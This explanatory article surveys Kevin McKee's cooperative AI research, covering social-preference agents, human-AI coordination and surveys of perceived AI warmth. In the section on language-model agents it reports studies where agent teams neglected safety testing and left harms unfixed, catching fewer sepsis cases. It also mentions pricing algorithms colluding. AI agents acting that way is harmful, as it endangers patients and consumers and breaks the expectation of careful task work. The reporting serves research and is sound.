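# Kevin R. McKee on cooperative AI and the social psychology of agents

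## Kevin McKee's research and the case for cooperative AI

Kevin R. McKee is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who brings ideas and methods from social psychology into the study of artificial agents. Much of this work belongs to cooperative AI, the branch of AI research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It includes simulations of agents with built-in social preferences, surveys of how warm and how competent people find AI systems, and games that people play for money with trained agents. Nearly all of it has co-authors. (Kevin L. McKee is a different AI researcher.)

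McKee joined DeepMind in 2017. The index ML Anthology lists McKee as a co-author of two papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Edward Hughes is first author of the 2018 paper, on agents averse to inequality, and DJ Strouse is first author of the 2021 paper, on training agents to collaborate with people without human data. In *Advocating for the LGBTQ+ community in AI research*, a DeepMind staff interview from about five years after joining, McKee traced part of the approach to a model of altruism from social psychology, in which people consider the outcomes of those around them as well as their own. For example, someone buying lunch for two skips a favorite shop that the friend hates and looks for one they both like. McKee called this "reward sharing" and said it had inspired the design of cooperative agents for people to play with.

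McKee now works in a different area, AI for education. According to a 2026 speaker page for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, McKee leads evaluations for Google DeepMind's AI for Education team, directing work that ranges from expert assessments of how models teach to large randomized trials of AI tutoring.

### Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. It is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. After the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When a second agent is added to the environment, each agent's reward also depends on what the other does.

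In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table uses the payoffs from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), with A's reward first in each cell.

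| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A therefore gets half a point more by defecting, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from decades of work on multi-agent learning that independent learners, which learn only from their own reward, usually converge on defection in one-shot dilemmas.

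### What the 2020 agenda proposed

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared in December 2020. Its eight authors are Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, McKee, Joel Z. Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. It is a research agenda that reports no experiments, and its only new data are citation counts. It can therefore show that a question is worth asking but not that any particular method works.

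"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It calls this problem "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. That seems a little generous, given the paper's version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other. Both get 0 if neither swerves and 1 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The rewards therefore total 2 in all three outcomes that avoid a crash. If joint welfare is the sum of the rewards, maximizing it rules out crashing but doesn't settle who should give way, which is what the drivers disagree about.

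Dafoe and colleagues sort cooperation problems along several dimensions. One is how far the parties' interests coincide, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Another is who the parties are. Cooperation among machines may involve faster communication and stranger strategies than cooperation among people, and the authors expect research on groups that contain both to draw heavily on social psychology, sociology and behavioral economics. The dimension that takes most getting used to is the point of view. A researcher can take the side of one individual who wants to do well among others, or that of a social planner who wants the whole population to do well and can change its rules. (McKee and co-authors later tested an artificial social planner on groups of people.)

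Self-driving cars serve as the running example for the four capabilities that the agenda wants researchers to build.

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do and knowing the beliefs and aims behind their actions. A self-driving car needs to work out whether a pedestrian walking with a phone has noticed it, and whether the driver in the next lane is trying to cross several lanes at once.

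*Communication* includes reading a police officer's wave at an intersection and warning the cars behind about debris on the road. It also includes showing that the car has stopped in a narrow parking lot because it is waiting for someone ahead to pull out.

*Commitment* is necessary when information isn't enough. Car A wants to cross busy traffic, and car B would open a gap if it could be sure that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. Even if A intends to move on, B needs a reason to trust that it will.

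*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape everyone's choices. Examples include the convention of driving on one side of the road, a congestion charge, and a navigation app that steers a population of drivers toward routes that leave them better off.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why commitment is treated as a separate topic. Both players already know all the payoffs, and talking doesn't change them. But if A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B has to choose between 1 (both cooperate) and 0 (both defect), so a selfish B cooperates. Repeating the game can also make cooperation the selfish choice. If each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects, a defector gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while a cooperator gets 1 in every round. With the payoffs above, a selfish player does at least as well by cooperating as long as the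 chance of another round is at least one in three.

### Why mixed motives, and why a narrow field

By 2020 the famous results in multi-agent AI had come from chess, go, poker and StarCraft. These are contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues grant that such games were a sensible place to start, since with two players they have clean mathematical solutions and worst-case guarantees. They also give the players nothing to cooperate about. Using keywords as a rough proxy for what a paper studied, the authors found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning sent around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict. The share was 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. They add that among the 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. (A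 count of possible games doesn't tell us how often people meet each kind. The authors say only that they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world too.)

Researchers were already moving toward games of pure common interest, such as the cooking game Overcooked. According to the agenda, these games leave out problems of trust, deception and commitment because all the players want the same thing. Those problems arise only when motives are mixed, as they are in most dealings between people.

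The move makes failures to cooperate harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when today's language models fail to cooperate in a game of pure common interest, the failure is one of skill, because nobody has a reason to defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same failure could come from incompetence or from a correct reading of the payoffs, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

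The authors also wanted to keep the field narrow, because they feared that "cooperative AI" would otherwise become indistinguishable from "aligned", "trustworthy" and "beneficial" AI. Alignment research tries to give a machine the preferences that its human principal intends. The authors call this a "vertical" problem, since one party has priority over the other, and place it largely outside the field. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and works on "horizontal" problems between several principals who all count. For example, even if two people each have a perfectly obedient assistant, the assistants will still have to bargain with each other.

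I think the cooperative AI agenda's distinction between improving agents' cooperation and changing their preferences is useful but less clear than the agenda suggests. McKee's own simulations, for example, blur it by building a concern for others' reward into the agents, which changes their preferences. One can preserve the distinction by holding the human principals' preferences fixed and treating the agents' preferences as a design choice.

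### The misuse of cooperative skill

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the risks of cooperative AI. Better cooperation helps the people who cooperate but may hurt everyone else. Criminals cooperate through darkweb markets and their reputation systems, and firms cooperate to fix prices. The paper cites work suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even when firms don't communicate explicitly. A second worry is that cooperative skills are hard to separate from coercive ones. Knowing what someone wants also reveals where they are vulnerable, and an agent that can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat. Coercion can also support cooperation, since contracts work partly because the parties accept punishment for breaking them.

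They answer with the hypothesis that large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend, on balance, to improve welfare, and they offer three arguments for it.

- The direct effect of cooperation is to benefit those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone gains the skill, the direct effect plausibly wins.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay roughly level. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
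- In evolution and in history, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

The first argument is the strongest, but it depends on the words "broadly distributed", so it offers little comfort if one company or state gets far ahead of the rest. The second works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, as the paper concedes. For destructive threats, the paper relies on deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example, and that argument holds only as long as deterrence does. The historical argument is the weakest, because we can observe only the structures that survived, and a large state can last a long time without being good for its people. The paper leaves open when the harms outweigh the gains, but it suggests where to look for safer skills: contracts that need everyone's consent may favor cooperation more than one-sided commitments do, and a listener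 can ignore cheap talk that doesn't help.

### The agenda's questions in language-model agents

Several of these questions have since arisen in working systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from failures, whereas the 2020 agenda started from capabilities. Hughes, Leibo and Larson worked on both, but McKee is not an author of the later report. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to. It also lists collusion, which the agenda treated as a downside, as a separate failure mode, and its case studies include algorithmic collusion in the German retail gasoline market.

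One of their experiments resembles the agenda's driving example. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialized pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialized models. Because the researchers trained the two models to disagree, the failure rate is weak evidence about real roads, but the experiment shows that two drivers who are each competent at home can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues expect such miscoordination to ease as models improve. They are less hopeful about conflict, where greater capability may make outcomes worse.

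Commitment has had the most direct test. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas, first without and then with mechanisms that closely match the agenda's list of commitment devices. They scaled the payoffs so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no further rules | 0.07 |
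| Reputation, with partners' own histories | New partner each round; the record also covers the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple | New partner each round; the record covers the partner's past rounds | 0.32 |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players may hand the decision to a third party whose plan is public | 0.70 |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

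Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The researchers had told each model to maximize its own points, which defection does in a one-shot dilemma, so this is weaker evidence of selfishness than it looks. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, yet in practice reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gain. Contracts had the advantage of perfect enforcement at no cost, which is rare outside a game.

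Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, study a situation closer to that of car A and car B. Their agents cross a colored board and need each other's chips to enter some of the squares. In one version, an agent can promise chips for a partner's later moves and then fail to hand them over. The agents cooperated poorly on boards where only one player could reach the goal alone. Letting them negotiate binding contracts beforehand could improve on ordinary trading.

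The results hardest to fit within the agenda's scope come from teams of agents that share a goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed the models' ethical specifications less well. In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a classifier that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of nine than for a single agent. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same model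 had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose an explanation from social psychology. In the bystander studies of the 1960s, people in a group were slower to help because each could leave it to the others. Agents in teams likewise tested the whole system less often, and when they found harm, they fixed it less often. Once the researchers accounted for those behaviors statistically, most of the sepsis gap disappeared. Peer review and group chat were unreliable remedies. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the coordinator write a safety document for everyone. All the models were Anthropic's, and the link between diffused responsibility and the safety gap was weaker on the recommender. Still, each agent had had alignment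 training and none had a rival goal, so neither half of the vertical and horizontal division quite covers what went wrong.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but they struggle to work with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

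The players in these experiments are all language models. Dafoe and colleagues had warned against assuming that what works among machines will work with people. They gave the example of self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in subtle ways such as inching forward at an intersection.

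## Simulations of agents with different social preferences

Contracts and mediators get selfish agents to cooperate by changing the rules of the game. McKee's early simulations instead change what the agent counts as a reward, based on a theory of how people make a similar change themselves.

### How preferences change a game

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut began developing interdependence theory in the 1950s. The rules of a game fix its *given* payoffs. According to the theory, a player transforms these by taking the other player's outcomes into account, then acts on the resulting *effective* payoffs. The table shows player A's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, and how they change if A cares only about B's payoff (altruistic) or only about being ahead of B (competitive).

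| Choices | Given | Altruistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A competitive A gains 2 points by defecting, compared with half a point on the given payoffs. An altruistic A gains 1.5 by cooperating, whatever B does, so A no longer faces a dilemma even though the rules are the same. (A can still be a victim. If B defects, A loses half a point under the rules, however good A feels about it.)

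### Social Value Orientation as a reward

Psychologists use Social Value Orientation (SVO) to describe how a person prefers reward to be divided between themselves and others, expressed as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents SVOs between 0° and 90°. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, an agent at 45° wants to earn the same as the others earn on average, and an agent at 90° wants the others to have everything. Two formulas turn this into something an agent can learn from:

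reward angle = atan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |SVO − reward angle|

The reward angle describes how rewards were actually divided. The agent loses utility equal to the weight w times the gap between that angle and its SVO.

With an illustrative weight of w = 5 and angles in radians (45° is 0.785), an agent that earns 4 while the others average 2 has a reward angle of atan(2/4) = 0.464. For a 45° agent, the gap is 0.322 and the utility is 4 − 5 × 0.322 = 2.39. If everyone earns 3, the gap is zero and the utility is 3.00, so the 45° agent gives up a point of its own reward for an equal split. If w is below about 3.1, it prefers the outcome in which it earns 4.

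A 0° agent scores the same two outcomes 1.68 and −0.93. It prefers (4, 2), as a selfish agent should, but a plain reward maximizer would score them 4 and 3. The 0° agent loses utility whenever the others gain. If it earns 3, its utility is 3.00 when the others earn nothing and −0.93 when they also earn 3. McKee and colleagues describe their 0° agents as individualistic or selfish, but when w is above zero these agents are also a little spiteful, so they are an imperfect baseline for ordinary self-interest.

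### The two games

In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples worth 1 point each from patches scattered over a grid. An apple grows back only if there are unharvested apples nearby, so once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the patch is gone for good. The group does best if everyone leaves the last apples alone. But an agent that eats one gets the point immediately, while an agent that leaves it benefits only later, and only if everyone else leaves it too.

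In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard beside a river that slowly fills with pollution. When the pollution gets too high, the apples stop growing. Agents can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and they have to leave the orchard to do it, so each agent earns more if another one does the cleaning. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 point from the agent that fired it.

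The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, repeatedly drawing groups of five for episodes of 1,000 steps, so each agent's companions kept changing. For each game, they trained 12 homogeneous populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations, drawing the SVOs from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. They set w at 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup because those values gave populations of pure altruists the highest returns, so any bias from the tuning would favor altruists.

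### What the populations earned

Collective return adds up the agents' rewards. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Homogeneous | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Homogeneous | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
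| Heterogeneous | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Heterogeneous | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Heterogeneous | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned by far the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few of them received most of it. In Cleanup, the heterogeneous populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists, and the reward was spread far more evenly. Because a few high-earning agents can raise the total even when most earn little, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. Heterogeneous populations had a median of 27.8 in HarvestPatch, compared with 15.8 for homogeneous ones, and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup. Both differences were statistically significant.

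A group of altruists can become very unequal because each agent wants to earn nothing while the others earn something, and they can't all have that. If five altruists share the apples equally, each misses its target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one altruist takes all the apples, it misses by 90° and the other four are exactly on target. The group therefore comes closest to satisfying its preferences when rewards are as unequal as possible. That is roughly what happened in training, where most agents did the selfless work and a small number specialized in collecting the reward. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed this problem in two-person games, where someone whose partner acts for their benefit often does better by accepting than by being equally selfless.

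To see how SVO affected behavior, the researchers picked one successful population per game, each with a mean of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. Agents with higher SVOs ended up with reward divisions that favored others more, though somewhat less than their targets specified. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also kept farther from other agents, which helps because several agents in one patch soon strip it. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, whereas a group that follows its short-term incentives waits for the orchard to run out. The SVO formula includes only rewards, so the agents had to learn for themselves what being generous required in each game. Because the researchers chose both populations from the successful ones, the recordings don't show how often a high SVO leads to good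 habits.

### Is diversity what helps?

The paper's main claim is that diversity in SVO helps. Its comparison of medians supports this only weakly, because the homogeneous and heterogeneous populations differ in more than diversity. A third of the homogeneous populations consisted of pure altruists, whose typical member earned little, and another third consisted of agents at 0°. No heterogeneous population had a mean at either extreme. The best heterogeneous results came at a mean of 75°, where there was no homogeneous population for comparison.

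The averages match only at 45°. There, heterogeneous populations earned 764.1 in HarvestPatch and homogeneous ones earned 665.9, a difference of less than half a standard deviation among the heterogeneous populations. In Cleanup, heterogeneous populations earned 6.3 and homogeneous ones 1.1, so both failed. Equality was slightly lower in the heterogeneous populations in HarvestPatch (0.95 against 0.97) and clearly lower in Cleanup (0.38 against 0.54).

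Better evidence comes from comparing the heterogeneous populations with each other, because the researchers varied the spread of SVOs separately from the mean. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return when the mean was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). The same test found no significant interaction in Cleanup (p = 0.30). A more cautious reading is that populations do well when their members are very generous but not perfectly so, and that diversity may add a little. Training homogeneous populations at 75° would largely settle whether this reading is right.

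The paper's use of "generalized" for the policies of agents from diverse populations is also open to question, because median return shows that success was widespread within a population but doesn't show how an agent would do with unfamiliar agents.

### Diverse training and unfamiliar partners

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game, agents behaved more differently when their population had a mix of social value orientations (SVOs), but giving all the agents similar preferences made no difference. Larger populations also behaved more diversely, even without SVO. More diverse behavior didn't always improve performance, however. Agents from populations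 of eight earned no more in HarvestPatch than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, though they earned more in the cooking game Overcooked and won more often in Capture the Flag.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), by Madhushani, Leibo, McKee and colleagues, applied SVO to games with different payoffs. It used a simpler formula, in which an agent's effective reward is its own reward times the cosine of its SVO plus the others' average reward times the sine. A 0° agent now simply maximizes its own reward, and a 45° agent now scores (4, 2) and (3, 3) equally, at 4.24, because only the total matters. Results for "45° agents" in two papers can therefore describe agents with different preferences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also treats SVO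 as a weighted sum of rewards, and models fairness as a separate preference.

Madhushani and colleagues first trained partners with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, then trained a selfish learner to do as well as it could with them. They then tested the learner with partners it had not trained with. The scores below are averages over the tests, with each test scaled from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best.

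| Game | Learner trained with diverse SVOs | Learner trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

Stag Hunt rewards both players for cooperating if they can trust each other to do it. The learner with diverse partners met some who cooperated and some who didn't, and it learned to respond in kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diverse partners either always cooperated or always defected, and the best selfish reply to both is to defect. The learner therefore defected against everybody, including new partners who would have repaid cooperation. Learners with selfish training partners also defected against everybody but still scored a little higher, which Madhushani and colleagues could not explain. The diverse partners varied in generosity, but the learner seems to have needed partners whose behavior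 depended on its own.

### Partner diversity with human players

Unfamiliar agents are convenient test partners, but testing with unfamiliar people is more important. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of partner diversity with human players in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup and share the reward for each dish.

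Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. The researchers first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point, and saved every agent at the start, halfway to its final score, and at the end. Then they trained a new agent with all of these saved partners. Agents with different starting points settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on, and the early versions stand in for beginners. The saved partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

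In the study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a shared population, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of these alternatives. One participant said some partners seemed to know they had to move around the player, while others got stuck until the player moved.

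Training with early versions of the partners was essential. In tests with a model of a human player, teams delivered 10.6 dishes on average when the agent had trained with these versions and 4.7 when it had not. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the partners' neural networks as well added nothing, so the useful diversity was in skill and habit. Because players in Overcooked have fully shared interests, the study doesn't test whether diverse *values* help in a social dilemma. Human data could still be useful. The model of human play came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers kept for testing, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

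Later work has qualified the emphasis on partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent only with copies of itself but in an enormous variety of kitchens. It worked better with people than did agents trained with diverse partners in one kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, then varied both. In a test with 73 human players, their agent outscored both the Fictitious Co-Play agent and the agent trained only on varied kitchens. The test used two kitchens that were new to their agent but that the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained in. Partner diversity still seems useful, but in 2021 it was credited with solving a problem that depends partly on the variety of environments an agent trains in.

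### A model of reputation, checked against people

A simulation can also serve as a theory of what people do. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses the river-cleaning game this way, with 120 agents and 120 people playing in groups of five. Instead of an SVO, the agents had a concern for reputation. An agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and about a fifteenth as much for exceeding the average by the same amount. Players could tell one another apart and see who was contributing in some rounds, but were anonymous in others.

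The agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. This nearly follows from the formula, which rewards them for keeping up with the others. The more interesting predictions were about how they would organize the work, which is not part of the formula. Identifiable agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and identifiable people did the same. Groups of people who took turns more also tended to earn more.

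The match is a success for the model, because the agents could have solved the problem in other ways. But the match is only rough. Identifiability affected turn-taking much more clearly in the agents than in the people, with an F ratio (the size of an effect relative to background variation) of 758 against 29. Concern for reputation also isn't the only possible explanation for the people's behavior. Players could fine one another, and it is easier to fine a shirker or remember whose turn it is when players can tell who is who.

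### Preferences without access to others' rewards

The reputation model requires data on how much others have cleaned, which an onlooker can see, while SVO requires data on how much reward they have received. A simulation can supply those rewards, but a car cannot read the reward of a car from another manufacturer, let alone a pedestrian's.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have agents estimate each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The agent uses this estimate in an ordinary social preference, such as SVO or inequality aversion.

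In Cleanup, agents that used estimated rewards produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. In a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can escape, plain learners never pulled it, while the best agents using estimates reached the optimum. SVO agents using estimates got only about halfway there. In a game related to HarvestPatch, agents that saw the true rewards still achieved the highest total.

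The split between workers and receivers also reappeared in Cleanup. Agents that simply valued the others' true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode, but the poorest of the five earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that used estimates collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the work almost equally. The split appeared with a different preference and learning algorithm, which suggests that it comes from unconditional benevolence rather than a quirk of the 2020 formula.

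Mohamed and colleagues remove only part of the practical obstacle. During training, their agents still receive a record of what every other agent observed and did. The estimates are also accurate only if everyone finds the same things rewarding. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, the group kept cooperating, but those two got no larger share of the apples. An agent working with a person would not have the person's view of the scene, and it would have little reason to assume that the person finds the same things rewarding.

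## Surveys of how people judge AI systems

When a person and an AI agent work together, each has to guess the other's goals. McKee's surveys study how people guess the agent's goals. They build on the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that the social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to explain how people judge one another.

According to the model, people mainly judge others on two things. Warmth is perceived good intent, or whether someone seems friendly and trustworthy. Competence is the perceived ability to carry out one's intentions. Warmth follows from covariation of interests, the degree to which one party does well when the other does, so teammates tend to seem warm and rivals cold. Competence follows from status, because people tend to assume that those in high positions got there through ability. (The assumption also makes existing hierarchies look fair, which may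 be part of its appeal.)

Psychologists had already applied the model to animals, consumer brands and robots. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) extended it to a wide range of AI systems in nine studies with 3,300 participants. In the last study, participants played a game for money. McKee, Bai and Fiske also added the hypothesis that a system seems more competent if it acts without waiting for human direction, because one that only turns inputs into outputs looks more like a device.

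### AI systems compared with tools

The first three studies had 30 participants each. Everyone considered three AI systems (a virtual assistant, a recommender system and a game opponent) and three ordinary tools with similar uses. In Study 1, participants rated how much each one had intentions, goals and "a mind of its own", and the AI systems scored higher. The difference between AI systems and tools accounted for about 11% of the variation in perceived intentions and goals, and 15% of the variation in perceived mind.

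In Study 2, participants imagined using each item. They expected to be no more grateful to an AI system than to a tool, but slightly more likely to thank it (2% of the variation). In Study 3, they read about someone else thanking the item and found this more appropriate for AI systems than for tools (9% of the variation).

McKee and colleagues conclude that people see AI systems as social actors. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that AI systems seem more like social actors than tools do, because none of the three studies included a person for comparison. Thanking a machine without feeling grateful may also just be habit, since a virtual assistant talks and people are used to thanking whoever answers them.

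### What people write about AI

The 99 participants in Study 4 wrote a few sentences about each of 14 systems, including Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender. Those who didn't know a system wrote what they would want to know about it. A program then looked up the words in psychological dictionaries. On average, 9.4% of the content concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. In Study 5, 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, and the shares were 8.5% for warmth and 11.5% for competence.

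These figures measure how much people talk about warmth, not how warm they find a system, because "untrustworthy" counts as a warmth word just as "trustworthy" does. Recommender systems had the highest share of warmth words in Study 4, at 10%, but participants in Study 6 rated them about as cold as game opponents.

People used competence words more often than warmth words to describe AI systems, 1.14 times as often in Study 4 and 1.36 times as often in Study 5. When people describe human groups, they usually dwell more on warmth. McKee and colleagues treat the reversal as a hint that needs more evidence. That caution seems right, because the differences were modest and people who are asked about a product will naturally say how well it works.

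### What makes a system seem warm or competent

In Study 6, 154 people rated 15 systems on five-point scales. Game opponents averaged 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. Virtual assistants scored about the same on competence (3.68) but higher on warmth (3.11). Recommender systems scored lower on competence (3.27) and about the same as game opponents on warmth (2.70). Across all the systems, competence ratings exceeded warmth ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations.

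Studies 7 and 8 were experiments with 901 and 903 people. Each participant read a short story about a fictional system called Rho. In Study 7, the stories varied what Rho found rewarding. For example, one game-playing Rho found it rewarding to help a partner win, and another to beat its opponents. In Study 8, Rho either acted on its own initiative or waited for a prompt. About a third of the participants in each study got no such information, and the comparisons below leave them out.

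| Link | Study | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation of interests and warmth | 6 | Correlation | 0.42 points of warmth per point |
| Status and competence | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 points of competence per point |
| Autonomy and competence | 6 | Correlation | 0.25 points of competence per point |
| Effect of reward information on perceived covariation of interests | 7 | Experiment | 3.15 to 3.31 |
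| Perceived covariation of interests and warmth | 7 | Correlation | 0.56 points of warmth per point |
| Effect of autonomy information on perceived autonomy | 8 | Experiment | 2.80 to 3.42 |
| Perceived autonomy and competence | 8 | Correlation | 0.35 points of competence per point |

The autonomy information shifted perceived autonomy by about half a standard deviation, while the reward information shifted perceived covariation of interests by about a sixth of a standard deviation (p = 0.037).

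In both experiments, the link from that perception to warmth or competence is only a correlation between two answers from the same person on the same questionnaire. Someone who likes technology, for example, may rate Rho highly on everything. McKee and colleagues used mediation analysis, which combines the two steps, and estimated that the reward information raised warmth by 0.09 points and the autonomy information raised competence by 0.23. Those estimates are causal only if nothing else connects the two answers, and the first is tiny even if it is causal.

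The reward information may have had so little effect because of the question used to measure it. Participants rated eight traits, and the one that appears to stand for covariation of interests is "good for society". A game opponent can be good for society even when its interests conflict with the player's. "Good for society" is also close in meaning to "well-intentioned", which makes up half of the warmth scale, so a correlation between "good for society" and warmth is less informative than it looks.

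The other item on that scale is "warm". The scale's reliability was between 0.63 and 0.66 in Studies 6 to 8, which implies that the two ratings correlated at just under 0.5. Random noise of this kind usually hides links rather than creating them. But the two words may mean different things when people apply them to a machine. For example, a program that screens for cancer could seem well-intentioned but not warm.

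All the participants were US residents recruited through the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In Study 6, participants rated how "most Americans" see each system. This wording makes it easier to report unflattering views, but it measures beliefs about public opinion rather than the participants' own impressions. In Studies 7 and 8, participants gave their own views, but of a system that didn't exist. The real systems in the earlier studies predated the everyday use of chatbots.

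### The advice to developers and policymakers

McKee and colleagues advise developers and policymakers to consider the relationship a system sets up with people as well as what it can do. AI companies have often demonstrated their systems in competitive games, where opponents come across as competent and cold. The researchers think this may make trust and cooperation harder to build, particularly when people already worry about losing their jobs. They also recommend paying attention to the rewards used in training and to how a system times its actions around people. They argue that a system that responds well to people's needs will be warm as well as seem warm.

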